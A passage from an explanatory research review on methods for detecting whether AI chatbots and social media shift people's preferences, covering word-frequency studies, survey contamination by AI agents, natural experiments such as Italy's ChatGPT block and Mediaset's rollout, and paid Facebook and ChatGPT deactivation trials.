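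Placebo tests support these results. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, fitted an interrupted time series to 1.8 million engineering articles, controlling for calendar month and the pandemic. Thirty-one words associated with AI appeared 82 percent more often than projected. The excess was only 4 to 7 percent at placebo dates, and four equally formal words that AI doesn't particularly favour, such as "moreover", fell by 16 percent. The trend steepened after ChatGPT's release with no clear jump at the release itself, as one would expect from gradual adoption. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Korean, with an excess of up to 33 percent against placebo values of at most 2.9 points.

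But a surplus in written text may consist of words that a chatbot wrote and the author left in. The mix of authors may also have changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, points out that a raw shift in vocabulary combines changes in how people write with changes in who is writing. Cohort replacement creates the same difficulty for opinion surveys.

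Unscripted speech comes closer to showing a change in people. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026), analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, using software to exclude scripted episodes. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a synthetic control, a weighted average of words it neither favours nor avoids. Before ChatGPT's release, the frequency of the word and that of its control had followed the same path. They left close synonyms out of the control because ChatGPT might have affected those too.

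Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than the baseline predicted. The rise was only 9 percent in a sample covering all subjects, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT's writing, 28 became more common, though the evidence was clear for only 13 of them. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, the average effect was close to zero.

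Use of "delve" declined from mid-2024 and ended 35 percent below the baseline in the all-subjects sample. By then people had come to associate the word with AI, and newer models used it less. A study that compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise. If preferences can also rise and fall, two surveys a few years apart could miss a real effect.

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot can change how people speak. They had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time, and only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment was a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

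In Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*, Yakura says that a shift in language can reshape thinking and culture. That may be true, but the study didn't test it. Someone can also pick up the word "meticulous" from a chatbot without wanting anything new.

Words are also much easier to study than wants. Researchers have years of monthly word counts, thousands of other words to build a baseline from, and a very large effect to find. An error of 4 to 7 percent, like the one found with Cokyasar's placebo dates, hardly matters when the rise is 82 percent. For a policy with 50 percent support, the same relative error would be 2 to 3.5 points, enough to hide the kind of drift researchers are looking for.

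### Why baselines are getting worse

Fewer and fewer people are unexposed to AI. Cokyasar cites a survey in which 84 percent of researchers used AI in their work in August 2025, up from 57 percent a year earlier, and notes that no comparable body of writing remains untouched by AI. The general population may use AI less, but people who still avoid it are increasingly unusual. Researchers are left comparing heavy users with light users, which misses any effect that both groups share. Projections from the pre-AI trend also become less accurate over time. If researchers misjudge that trend by half a point a year, their baseline is wrong by half a point after one year and four points after eight.

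AI may also be answering the surveys. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, programs that can operate websites by themselves and now fill in questionnaires in place of people. In a commentary on that paper, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) explain that paid participants use agents to earn a few dollars with less effort, and that the answers don't reveal this. Many surveys include attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, but *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were meant to catch careless humans and that language models can follow the instructions.

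Suppose 50 percent of people support free public transport, but AI agents answering surveys express support 70 percent of the time. If agents come to write a tenth of the survey answers, measured support rises to 52 percent even though nobody has changed their mind. This false drift would grow with AI use, so it would have the same timing as a real effect.

A survey question can change meaning even if its wording stays the same. In 2019, "Should companies use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people?" may have made people think of credit scores or robots, while now it probably makes many people think of chatbots. Answers could then change because people have a different technology in mind, even if their preferences haven't changed. Political questions can shift in the same way, since support for "protecting jobs" may mean opposition to imports in one decade and to automation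 in the next.

### What to record now

Researchers can still interview children who have not started using chatbots and adults who are about to get a new kind of AI product, though they can't go back and interview existing users before their first encounter with a chatbot. The interviews need to happen before the exposure, and holding them in person would make it harder for AI agents to answer on participants' behalf.

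Researchers also need to know when each person started using AI. A public release date is a poor substitute, because one person may begin in the first week and another three years later. Usage logs, collected with permission, would be more accurate than memory. The model each person used matters too, since Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than earlier versions did.

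Surveys should keep their wording, question order and interview method fixed. If a question has to change, researchers can give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half, then subtract the difference that the wording makes. Asking some respondents what they had in mind when they answered would help reveal changes in how people understand the questions.

Finally, researchers should publish their predictions before they see the data. They should state which preferences they expect AI to change, in which direction, by how much and how soon, and which they expect to stay the same. Yakura and colleagues' study suggests how to make these predictions. They measured how strongly ChatGPT favoured each of 3,535 words when it edited human texts, then checked whether the words it favoured most had spread most in speech. Researchers could similarly ask today's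 chatbots about hundreds of policies and store the replies. If public support later rose most for the policies that chatbots had favoured, and stayed on trend for the rest, an election or a recession would be a much less likely explanation for the rise.

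## What can bans, launches and uneven roll-outs reveal?

A new technology rarely reaches everywhere at once, so places that don't have it yet can serve as a baseline. Suppose a television channel reaches one valley in 1985 and the next in 1988, because a hill blocks the signal. For three years, the second valley shows roughly what the first would have been like without the channel. Researchers call this a natural experiment, an event outside their control that exposes some people and not others for reasons unrelated to what those people want.

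Natural experiments can run for years and take in whole communities. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, point out that the closest earlier trials, which paid people to use less social media, lasted between 1 and 12 weeks. Those trials also changed the habits of isolated individuals while most of their friends carried on as before. A roll-out reaches the friends too, so it includes the effects people have on one another, which a trial could capture only by randomising whole communities. The drawback is that the order in which people get the technology is not random.

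### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a chatbot becomes available in one region but not in its neighbour. Over the next two years, support for free public transport rises from 40 to 46 percent in the exposed region and from 41 to 44 percent in the comparison region. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(46 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 3 points

This relies on parallel trends, the assumption that support would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the chatbot. If support in the exposed region would have risen five points anyway, perhaps because its young population was growing, the chatbot's effect was one point, not three.

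Researchers usually test the assumption by checking whether the two regions moved together in earlier years. This helps, but noisy surveys can hide a divergence that was already under way. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, adds that the assumption depends on the scale used to measure change. Suppose the comparison region had started at 20 percent and risen to 22. If both regions would have gained the same number of points without the chatbot, the exposed region would have reached 42 percent, and the effect is four points. If both would have grown by the same proportion, it would have reached 44 percent, and the effect is two points. The choice of scale matters less when the regions start close together, which is why Eckles finds such comparisons more credible.

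When people's preferences affect their exposure, researchers can use an instrument, which is something that changes exposure but affects preferences in no other way. For example, hills might weaken the television signal in half of a group of otherwise similar towns. If the share of people who watch a channel is 20 percentage points lower in the hilly towns, and support for a party is one point lower, the channel's effect on the people whose viewing depended on the signal is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) uses lightning as an instrument. Frequent strikes damage telecoms equipment and make it more expensive to run, so mobile internet spread more slowly in stormy regions. The method would fail if lightning affected trust in government in another way, for example if storms cut off the electricity and people blamed the government.

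Staged roll-outs can introduce a less obvious bias. Suppose an app raises support by one point in its first year and by three more in its second, and nothing else changes. City A gets the app at the start of 2024 and City B at the start of 2025.

| Support at the end of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| City B | 40% | 40% | 41% |

A researcher who uses City A as the comparison for City B's launch finds that B gained one point in 2025 while A gained three. The estimated effect is −2 points, although the app raised support in both cities. The regression that economists long used for staggered roll-outs mixes in comparisons like this one. The resulting bias is a particular problem for studying preference drift, because it comes from effects that build up slowly. Newer methods remove the bias by comparing each place only with places that have not yet adopted,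 but the comparison ends when the last place adopts.

### Television, mobile internet and early Facebook

Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in about a fifth of American towns. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns and concluded that chance largely determined which ones had the channel by 2000, after adjusting for measured differences between them. Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in presidential elections in towns with Fox News.

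DellaVigna and Kaplan measured votes, which can change without any change in preferences. The abstract, reproduced on the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's website, mentions that Fox News also affected turnout, so some of the gain may have come from people who already leaned Republican. It also says that viewers may have been learning from a new source, in which case the effect could be temporary, or that the channel may have persuaded them permanently. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured.

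Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, lets researchers study effects over a much longer period. In the 1980s it showed mostly light entertainment and films. It had no news programmes until 1991, and Berlusconi did not found his party, Forza Italia, until the end of 1993. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) mapped the network's signal in 1985, when it reached about half of Italians. They compared nearby towns that would have had similar reception on flat land but had stronger or weaker signals because of hills. Signal strength had no clear relation to how these towns voted in 1976, 1979 or 1983.

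In 1994, Forza Italia's vote share was 0.85 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of signal strength. The gap was still about one point in 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when the towns with early access gave more votes to a new populist party, the Five Star Movement. Almost every town could watch Mediaset by 1990, so the gap came from only a few extra years of exposure. Assuming the effect grew steadily with each year of exposure, Durante and colleagues estimate that Forza Italia would have won about 1.5 points less in 1994 without entertainment television in the 1980s.

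In surveys of individual voters, an additional standard deviation of signal raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those 55 or over, with no clear effect at the ages in between. People who had watched as children later scored lower on tests of literacy and numeracy and took less interest in politics. Older viewers seem to have become attached to the network, and many went on to watch its pro-Berlusconi news. Because the children reached voting age gradually, the effect on them would have looked like cohort replacement in an ordinary opinion series.

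The same surveys come closer to measuring preferences than anything in the other three precedents. One more standard deviation of signal raised agreement that politicians only want people's votes by 6.3 points, and agreement that immigrants steal jobs by 4.3. It had no clear effect on views about abortion or equal rights for same-sex couples. The statements that gained support mostly express beliefs about politicians and the job market, while the questions on abortion and equal rights are closer to what people want. So entertainment television may have changed beliefs more than preferences. But the 95 percent confidence interval for wanting tighter abortion rules runs from about −2 to +5 points, so that effect could be as large as the one on agreement that immigrants steal jobs.

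To study trust, Guriev and colleagues matched the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for browsing and video, with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In an average region, 39 percent of people gained access over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. The lightning instrument supported this result. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

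Much of this drop looks like a change in beliefs. It occurred only where governments did not censor the internet, and in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government. People seem to have learned what their governments were like and judged them accordingly. But Guriev and colleagues conclude that better information can't fully explain the change in how people voted. In Europe, a decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 points and raised right-wing populists' share by 4.6 and left-wing populists' by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Some voters may have come to want something different, or populists may have been better at using social media.

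Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's effect on students' mental health. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Their study combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a student health survey. They estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 percent.

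Eckles, who has worked for Facebook, questions whether mental health at the colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook. The earliest group to get Facebook included elite universities, and the last group included many community colleges. Students in the earliest group already reported worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer clearly different from zero. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the earliest group also had the longest exposure, so leaving it out could make the effect look too small. They had also compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing elite universities with community colleges.

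A comment under Eckles's post quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who noted that the older regression for staggered roll-outs would have missed the effect that the newer methods found. Facebook also had no feed of content in 2004, so the result is weak evidence about recommenders.

### Blocks, outages and launches of AI

The effects on votes and trust were small, and researchers needed data from thousands of towns or hundreds of thousands of respondents to find them. Researchers studying AI have had less data to work with.

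In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block on 28 April (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Among those in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing new software fell by about half on the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Their total activity on the site did not clearly change.

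Many Italians got around the block on ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and averaged 20.6 points above the expected level over the week, on Google's relative scale. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that programmers' productivity initially fell by 8.7 percent, but notes that such evasion makes the estimated effect smaller. The average can also hide opposite effects on different groups. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes later results in which less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

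None of these studies measured attitudes, and a survey would probably not have detected a change. Suppose 5 percent of Italian adults used ChatGPT regularly, half of them evaded the block, and a month without it shifted the views of the other half by 0.1 SD. The national average would have moved by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 SD. Even a simple comparison of two countries would need around 2.5 million respondents in each to have a good chance of detecting that.

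A block is also a poor test for lasting drift. If a year of conversations has permanently changed what someone wants, her preferences won't change back when the chatbot is blocked, and the estimated effect of the block will be zero. A temporary block can reveal influence that fades quickly. It can also interrupt drift that is still under way, but four weeks may be too short for the effect to show.

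Outages are even shorter, and users can switch to a rival chatbot. But users don't choose when outages happen, so outages could help answer questions about immediate effects, such as where people look for information about candidates when their usual chatbot is down.

Longer bans on apps give preferences more time to change, but governments often impose them for political reasons. Ukraine banned the Russian social network VKontakte while the two countries were in conflict, and the conflict could have changed Ukrainians' views without the ban. When a restriction is lifted, people may not use what they can now reach. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), who gave Chinese internet users tools to get past censorship. Access alone did not increase demand for uncensored information, but political beliefs changed when the researchers also encouraged people to use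 it.

Companies' launch dates can make better natural experiments, since users don't control them. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses this date to study whether households replaced ordinary search engines with ChatGPT. Comparing households before and after they took up ChatGPT would have been misleading, because someone who starts using it for a new project might have searched differently anyway. The outcome is again behaviour, but a survey of political attitudes running at the time could have used the same date.

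The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that, over those weeks, the tool lengthened the median petition, previously 110 words, by about 54 words and made petitions 23 percent more similar to one another. It did not help them attract comments or signatures.

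Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in countries with access to an AI writing tool. Before the tool arrived, the most common verbs in petition titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards "implement" and "establish" became much more common. A researcher who treated the text of petitions as a record of what people want might conclude that wants had converged within weeks, even though the petitioners may have wanted the same things as before.

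Default settings might make a stronger design. Suppose a phone company turned on AI news summaries on one model and left them off on an almost identical one. Many owners would never change the setting, so the default would act as an instrument, exposing people who had no particular interest in AI. Researchers would need to survey both groups long enough to detect drift, and they would need usage data to know how many people had read the summaries. The two models would also need to have attracted similar buyers.

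When people choose for themselves whether to use AI, early adopters differ from everyone else. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 27.8 percent of American Democrats used AI at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans. Differences in education, industry and occupation accounted for the gap. A study that compared regions with high and low AI use would therefore partly compare graduates in office jobs with everyone else, and the politics of those groups may already have been diverging. Comparing the same places before and after a launch avoids this problem, but a worldwide launch leaves no unexposed region for comparison, as in Wang and colleagues' study of Reddit.

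### When events change how people use AI

Natural experiments can also mislead when a political event affects both attitudes and AI use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined this using 4.30 million published chatbot conversations. For the 2024 American presidential election, it compared ChatGPT conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the race for Donald Trump, using a collection that recorded the time and the user's rough location.

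The share of American conversations that touched on politics rose by 3.9 percentage points. Among the political ones, the share in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 points, a large increase given that users took a position in only 8.2 percent of all political conversations in the collection. The language also became more emotional, and the positions more extreme. Users elsewhere also talked somewhat more about politics, but they did not clearly take positions more often.

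Position-taking rose just as much in American political conversations that weren't about the election, so the rise wasn't simply due to more people asking about the result. But Zu compared conversations rather than following the same people over time, so the election may have drawn more opinionated users to the chatbot as well as making existing users more outspoken. Zu did not study whether the chatbot's replies persuaded anyone.

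A panel survey might therefore find increased partisanship among people who argued about politics with a chatbot that November, even if the chatbot didn't influence them.

Smaller elections have a similar effect. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses difference-in-differences with elections as the cause and AI use as the outcome. In eight American states that held primaries in May 2026, the political share of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude rose from about 0.4 percent in April to 0.5 percent in May. The share barely changed in 22 states that voted later, and the paper estimates that the primaries raised it by about 20 percent. Because a result from only eight states could be due to chance, the paper repeats the calculation for 210 topics and finds that only two increased more than politics did.

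If a new chatbot reached those eight states in May and the other 22 in June, comparing the two groups would mix the chatbot's effect with that of the primaries. Subtracting one group's change from the other's would not separate the two effects, because the campaigns peaked at different times. Researchers would need comparison states with the same election calendar and similar earlier trends.

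## What happens when people are paid to stop using a platform or a chatbot?

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for a time and compare them with users who keep using it. This lets researchers study the platform's effects without waiting for a government to block it. Any election campaign during the experiment reaches both groups alike, so it doesn't explain a difference between them.

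Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues set the pattern for these trials in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited 2,897 Facebook users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who quit knew less about the news but were happier and had less polarised political views. In 2020, a much larger trial tested whether the same would happen before a presidential election.

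### How a deactivation experiment works

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports two parallel experiments, one on each platform. Meta, a partner in the research, placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users.

The researchers then asked people who clicked on the invitation whether they would stay off the platform for one week for 25 dollars, and for six weeks for 150 dollars. In other trials, researchers ask people for the lowest sum they would accept, which also shows how much they value the platform.

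Those who agreed filled in a survey about their views. The researchers then randomly assigned 27 percent of them to quit for six weeks and the other 73 percent to quit for one week. They made the six-week group smaller because each member cost six times as much.

Participants could log back in at any time, but they lost the payment if they did. Meta's records showed who had stayed off the platform. During the five weeks when only the long-abstention group was being paid to stay away, 15 to 20 percent of its members used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90 percent of the control group. Both groups answered a second survey just after the election and a third in December. The researchers also checked public records to see who had voted or donated to a campaign.

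Because the control group also quits for a week, the two groups have much the same experience apart from the length of the break and the payment. If the controls carried on as usual, only the other group would have to give something up, and its members might drop out more often or guess what the researchers hoped to find. The disadvantage is that the trial compares six weeks off Facebook with one week off rather than with no break. If a single week off changed people's views and the change lasted, it would appear in both groups and cancel out.

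Some people in the long-abstention group kept using the platform, so the researchers scored how fully each person had quit:

score = (control group's average use − own use) ÷ control group's average use

Someone who never logged in scores 1, and someone who used the platform as often as the average control scores 0. If controls were active on 90 percent of days and the long-abstention group on 15 percent, that group's average score is (0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90 = 0.83. Dividing the difference between the groups by 0.83 corrects for incomplete compliance, as dividing by 0.6 did in the rent control example.

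### Who quits, and what they do instead

This estimate applies only to people who would quit for the payment offered. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited, 673,388 clicked, 52,821 agreed to take part and deactivate, and 19,857 (about one in 530 of those invited) met the remaining conditions, which included using Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers gave more weight to groups that the sample underrepresented, such as conservatives. But the study excludes anyone who would want $1,000 to give up Facebook for six weeks, and Facebook may influence them more than it influences people who can easily do without it. Quitting Facebook did reduce political participation more among heavy users than among light ones.

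The estimate also depends on what people do with the time they save. Among participants who let the researchers track their app use, controls spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who quit Facebook replaced about a quarter of that time, spending about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, and 1 on news apps. People who quit Instagram replaced more than half of their time on it, nearly all with other social apps. For them, the experiment partly compared one recommender with another. If all recommenders pushed people's preferences in the same direction, switching between them would hide much of the effect.

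Participants did not make up for the lost political content elsewhere. They reported getting political information from television, friends, news sites and other sources about 25 times a week, compared with 26 times among controls. Participants were therefore still regularly exposed to the campaign.

### The effects on political views

The 2020 experiments found little change in attitudes. Affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party, fell by 0.031 standard deviations among the 19,857 Facebook users and by 0.030 among the 15,585 Instagram users. Neither result met the study's threshold for statistical significance.

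The measure of issue polarisation comes closer to what people want. It combined opinions on eight subjects, including immigration, policing and unemployment benefits, and scored how far people leaned towards their own party's side. For both platforms, the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. In the 2018 trial, quitting Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people hear about a presidential campaign from so many sources that Facebook matters less, or that the choice of issues explains why the results differ.

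However, an index of polarisation can miss preference drift. If Facebook moved everyone slightly to the right, Republicans would become more polarised and Democrats less so, and the average might not change. Consistent with this, quitting Facebook made strong Democrats more polarised on the issues and seemed to make strong Republicans less so, as would happen if both had moved to the left. A direct measure also showed opinions becoming slightly less Republican, but the change was not statistically significant.

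The estimate for voting is in the same direction. The researchers scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Quitting Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, the equivalent of 1.3 percent of participants switching from Trump to Biden. If quitting had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5 percent of the time. That would normally count as significant, but a study that tests many outcomes will probably find a few such differences by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the value was 0.076, above the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance, so the result did not count as significant.

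Matthew Gentzkow, one of the lead researchers, said in Dolan (2024), *Did Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election?*, that an effect of this size could decide a close election if it was real. The true effect may be smaller, because people's opinion of Trump fell by only 0.013 SD. A fall of that size normally goes with a drop of about 0.008 in the vote measure, less than a third of the estimate. Quitting Instagram had no clear effect on voting.

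Quitting had clearer effects on what people did and knew. Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who quit Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who quit Instagram. Most of the fall was in posting about politics and signing petitions online, and some of it was automatic, since people can't post on a platform they have left. Turnout hardly changed. Knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 SD among those who quit Facebook, who were less likely to know, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were also less likely to believe some false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but the overall improvement in spotting falsehoods was not statistically significant.

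People's preference for Facebook itself did change in the 2018 trial. Afterward, those who had quit valued Facebook less than the controls did and used it much less. In 2020, too, people who had quit for six weeks spent 23 percent less time on Facebook, or 15 percent less on Instagram, than controls did after the payments ended. A lost habit could explain the lower use, but the lower value people put on Facebook suggests that some of them also wanted it less.

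### Bosnia, Cyprus and France

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, by contrast, a week without Facebook lowered people's regard for other ethnic groups by 0.24 SD. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) had expected it to improve these attitudes. Their study, *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, took place in July 2019, during the tense week when the country commemorated the Srebrenica genocide. The measure covered more than beliefs, since it included how warmly people felt towards the other groups and how willing they were to cooperate with them.

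People who quit Facebook spent more time with friends and family, which may explain this. In towns where most residents belonged to one ethnic group, those friends and family were probably of the same background, and Facebook may have been the main place to hear from anyone else. In these towns, quitting lowered people's regard for other ethnic groups, but it had no effect in more mixed towns. Asimovic and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

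The main result also has a weakness, because many people left the Bosnia trial once they learned which group they were in. Of those the researchers reached, 75 percent of the control group, who never quit the platform, finished the trial, but only 60 percent of the group asked to quit did. The two groups still looked similar on the traits the researchers had measured, but they may have differed in other ways.

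*Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* repeated the trial in Cyprus and found no clear overall effect. But in the 2021 part of the sample, the effect again depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline contacts were. The average effect in Bosnia may therefore be weak evidence about other countries, while the role of offline contacts looks somewhat more general. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (2025) describes plans for a trial in 23 countries with more than 8,000 participants, which could properly test whether these findings hold elsewhere.

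Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) offered people in France 80 euros to quit Facebook during the 2022 presidential election (*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*). To make the groups comparable, they had all 2,246 participants agree beforehand to quit if a lottery selected them. Quitting had almost no effect on feelings towards rival parties, opposing ideological groups or people with an African immigrant background. But halfway through, fewer than 40 percent of those paid to quit said they weren't checking their feed at all. Some may have misunderstood the question. If their answers were accurate, the trial tested a reduction in Facebook use more than a complete break, which would have made a small effect harder to find.

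### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up all AI assistants, so that they wouldn't switch to a rival chatbot. The treatment group was paid to abstain for fourteen days and the control group for one, at a rate of 40 dollars a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages from any device. The researchers could learn that someone had used a different chatbot on a phone only if that person told them.

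Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the treatment group than in the control group. Two weeks after the trial, when people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. The treatment group also met more people in person. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Neither working hours nor mood clearly changed.

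Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, while how much time they normally spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, a trial that introduces new users to a chatbot for a few weeks could miss effects that a deactivation experiment would find among established users. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

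The results on loneliness call for some caution. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the effect they found. When a study has too few participants for the size of the effect, the estimates that reach statistical significance are mostly overestimates. Also, about 26 percent of controls dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the treatment group, perhaps because controls earned less than $6 for abstaining while the treatment group could earn $80. Adjusting for recorded differences between those who left and those who stayed gave similar results.

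The trial measured people's social lives, not their political preferences, but it shows that researchers can run a deactivation experiment on chatbots. They could add questions about policy to the next one. The answers would depend partly on what people used in place of the chatbot. If a woman who stops using ChatGPT asks her brother about rent control instead, the experiment measures the difference between ChatGPT's influence and her brother's.

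A two-week break might also remove very little political conversation. In the study of American primaries, about 0.5 percent of conversations with Claude concerned politics. At that rate, someone who has ten chatbot conversations a day would miss 140 in two weeks, of which fewer than one, on average, would be political. It would be better to recruit people who regularly discuss politics with a chatbot, although the results would then apply only to them.

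### Why quitting is not the reverse of joining

Like Italy's block on ChatGPT, a paid break can't reveal changes that have already become permanent. Suppose ten years on a platform raise a man's support for stricter immigration rules from 4 to 6 on a 10-point scale, and his score falls only to 5.9 when researchers pay him to quit for six weeks. The experiment correctly estimates the effect of six weeks away as 0.1 points, but joining the platform raised his score by 2 points.

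People who quit Facebook also differ from people who never joined. Arceneaux and colleagues point out that people who plan to return may feel little need to form new habits. Someone who bought a newspaper every day before joining Facebook, for example, might not take out a subscription for a six-week break. So when quitters know less about the news, that doesn't show that Facebook made them better informed than if they had never joined.

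Quitters' friends also stay on the platform, whereas critics of social media are worried about what happened when nearly everyone joined (Felton, 2026). Gentzkow similarly said in Dolan's article that the 2020 results don't show what the world would have been like if Facebook and Instagram had never existed, and that the platforms may still increase polarisation over longer periods.

To test the effect of joining Facebook, Theocharis and Lowe (2016), in *Does Facebook increase political participation?*, recruited young Greeks without an account and randomly assigned some of them to open one and keep it for a year. After six months, the new users reported less political and civic participation than the others, online and offline. If quitting were the reverse of joining, people who left Facebook should have become more active, but in the American trial of 2020 they became less active. Other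 differences could explain the contrast, since the trials took place in different countries and years, and young Greeks who had stayed off Facebook were probably unusual. Still, researchers can't safely estimate the effect of joining by reversing the sign of a quitting experiment's result.

Experiments on joining are also becoming harder to run as non-users become scarce, so Zhao and colleagues expect deactivation experiments to become more necessary.

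## What did the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies find?

The trial that paid people to quit Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election was one part of a larger project. In the other experiments, people continued using the platforms while Meta changed what their feeds showed. These experiments come closer to testing the recommender itself, because participants kept their accounts and friends.

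Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the project. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* describes a team of 17 outside researchers working with Meta on 16 planned studies. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) explains that recruitment followed the pattern of the quitting trial. Meta placed invitations in the feeds of 14.6 million Facebook users, of whom 193,880 agreed to take part and 75,276 completed the opening survey. The researchers then randomly assigned these participants to an ordinary feed or to one of several altered ones. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not how.

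### What people saw in 2020

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured how one-sided feeds were, using Meta's predictions of every adult American user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). It gave each page and group the average score of its audience. The median user got 50.4 percent of posts from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7 percent from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from their own side. But political posts made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw.

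Political news was more divided. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues studied the links to political news that 208 million American users could have seen between September 2020 and the start of February 2021. For each of 640,000 links, they compared three audiences: everyone who could have seen it, those whose feeds showed it, and those who clicked on, liked, commented on or shared it. Iyer (2023) summarises their method and quotes the main results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

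The researchers used a segregation index to measure how separate the news sites seen by conservatives and liberals were. Suppose the sites that the average conservative sees have audiences that are 70 percent conservative, while the sites that the average liberal sees have audiences that are 35 percent conservative. The index is then 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. An index of 0 means both sides see the same mix of sites, and 1 means complete separation. For the sites that appeared in people's feeds, the index stayed at around 0.35.

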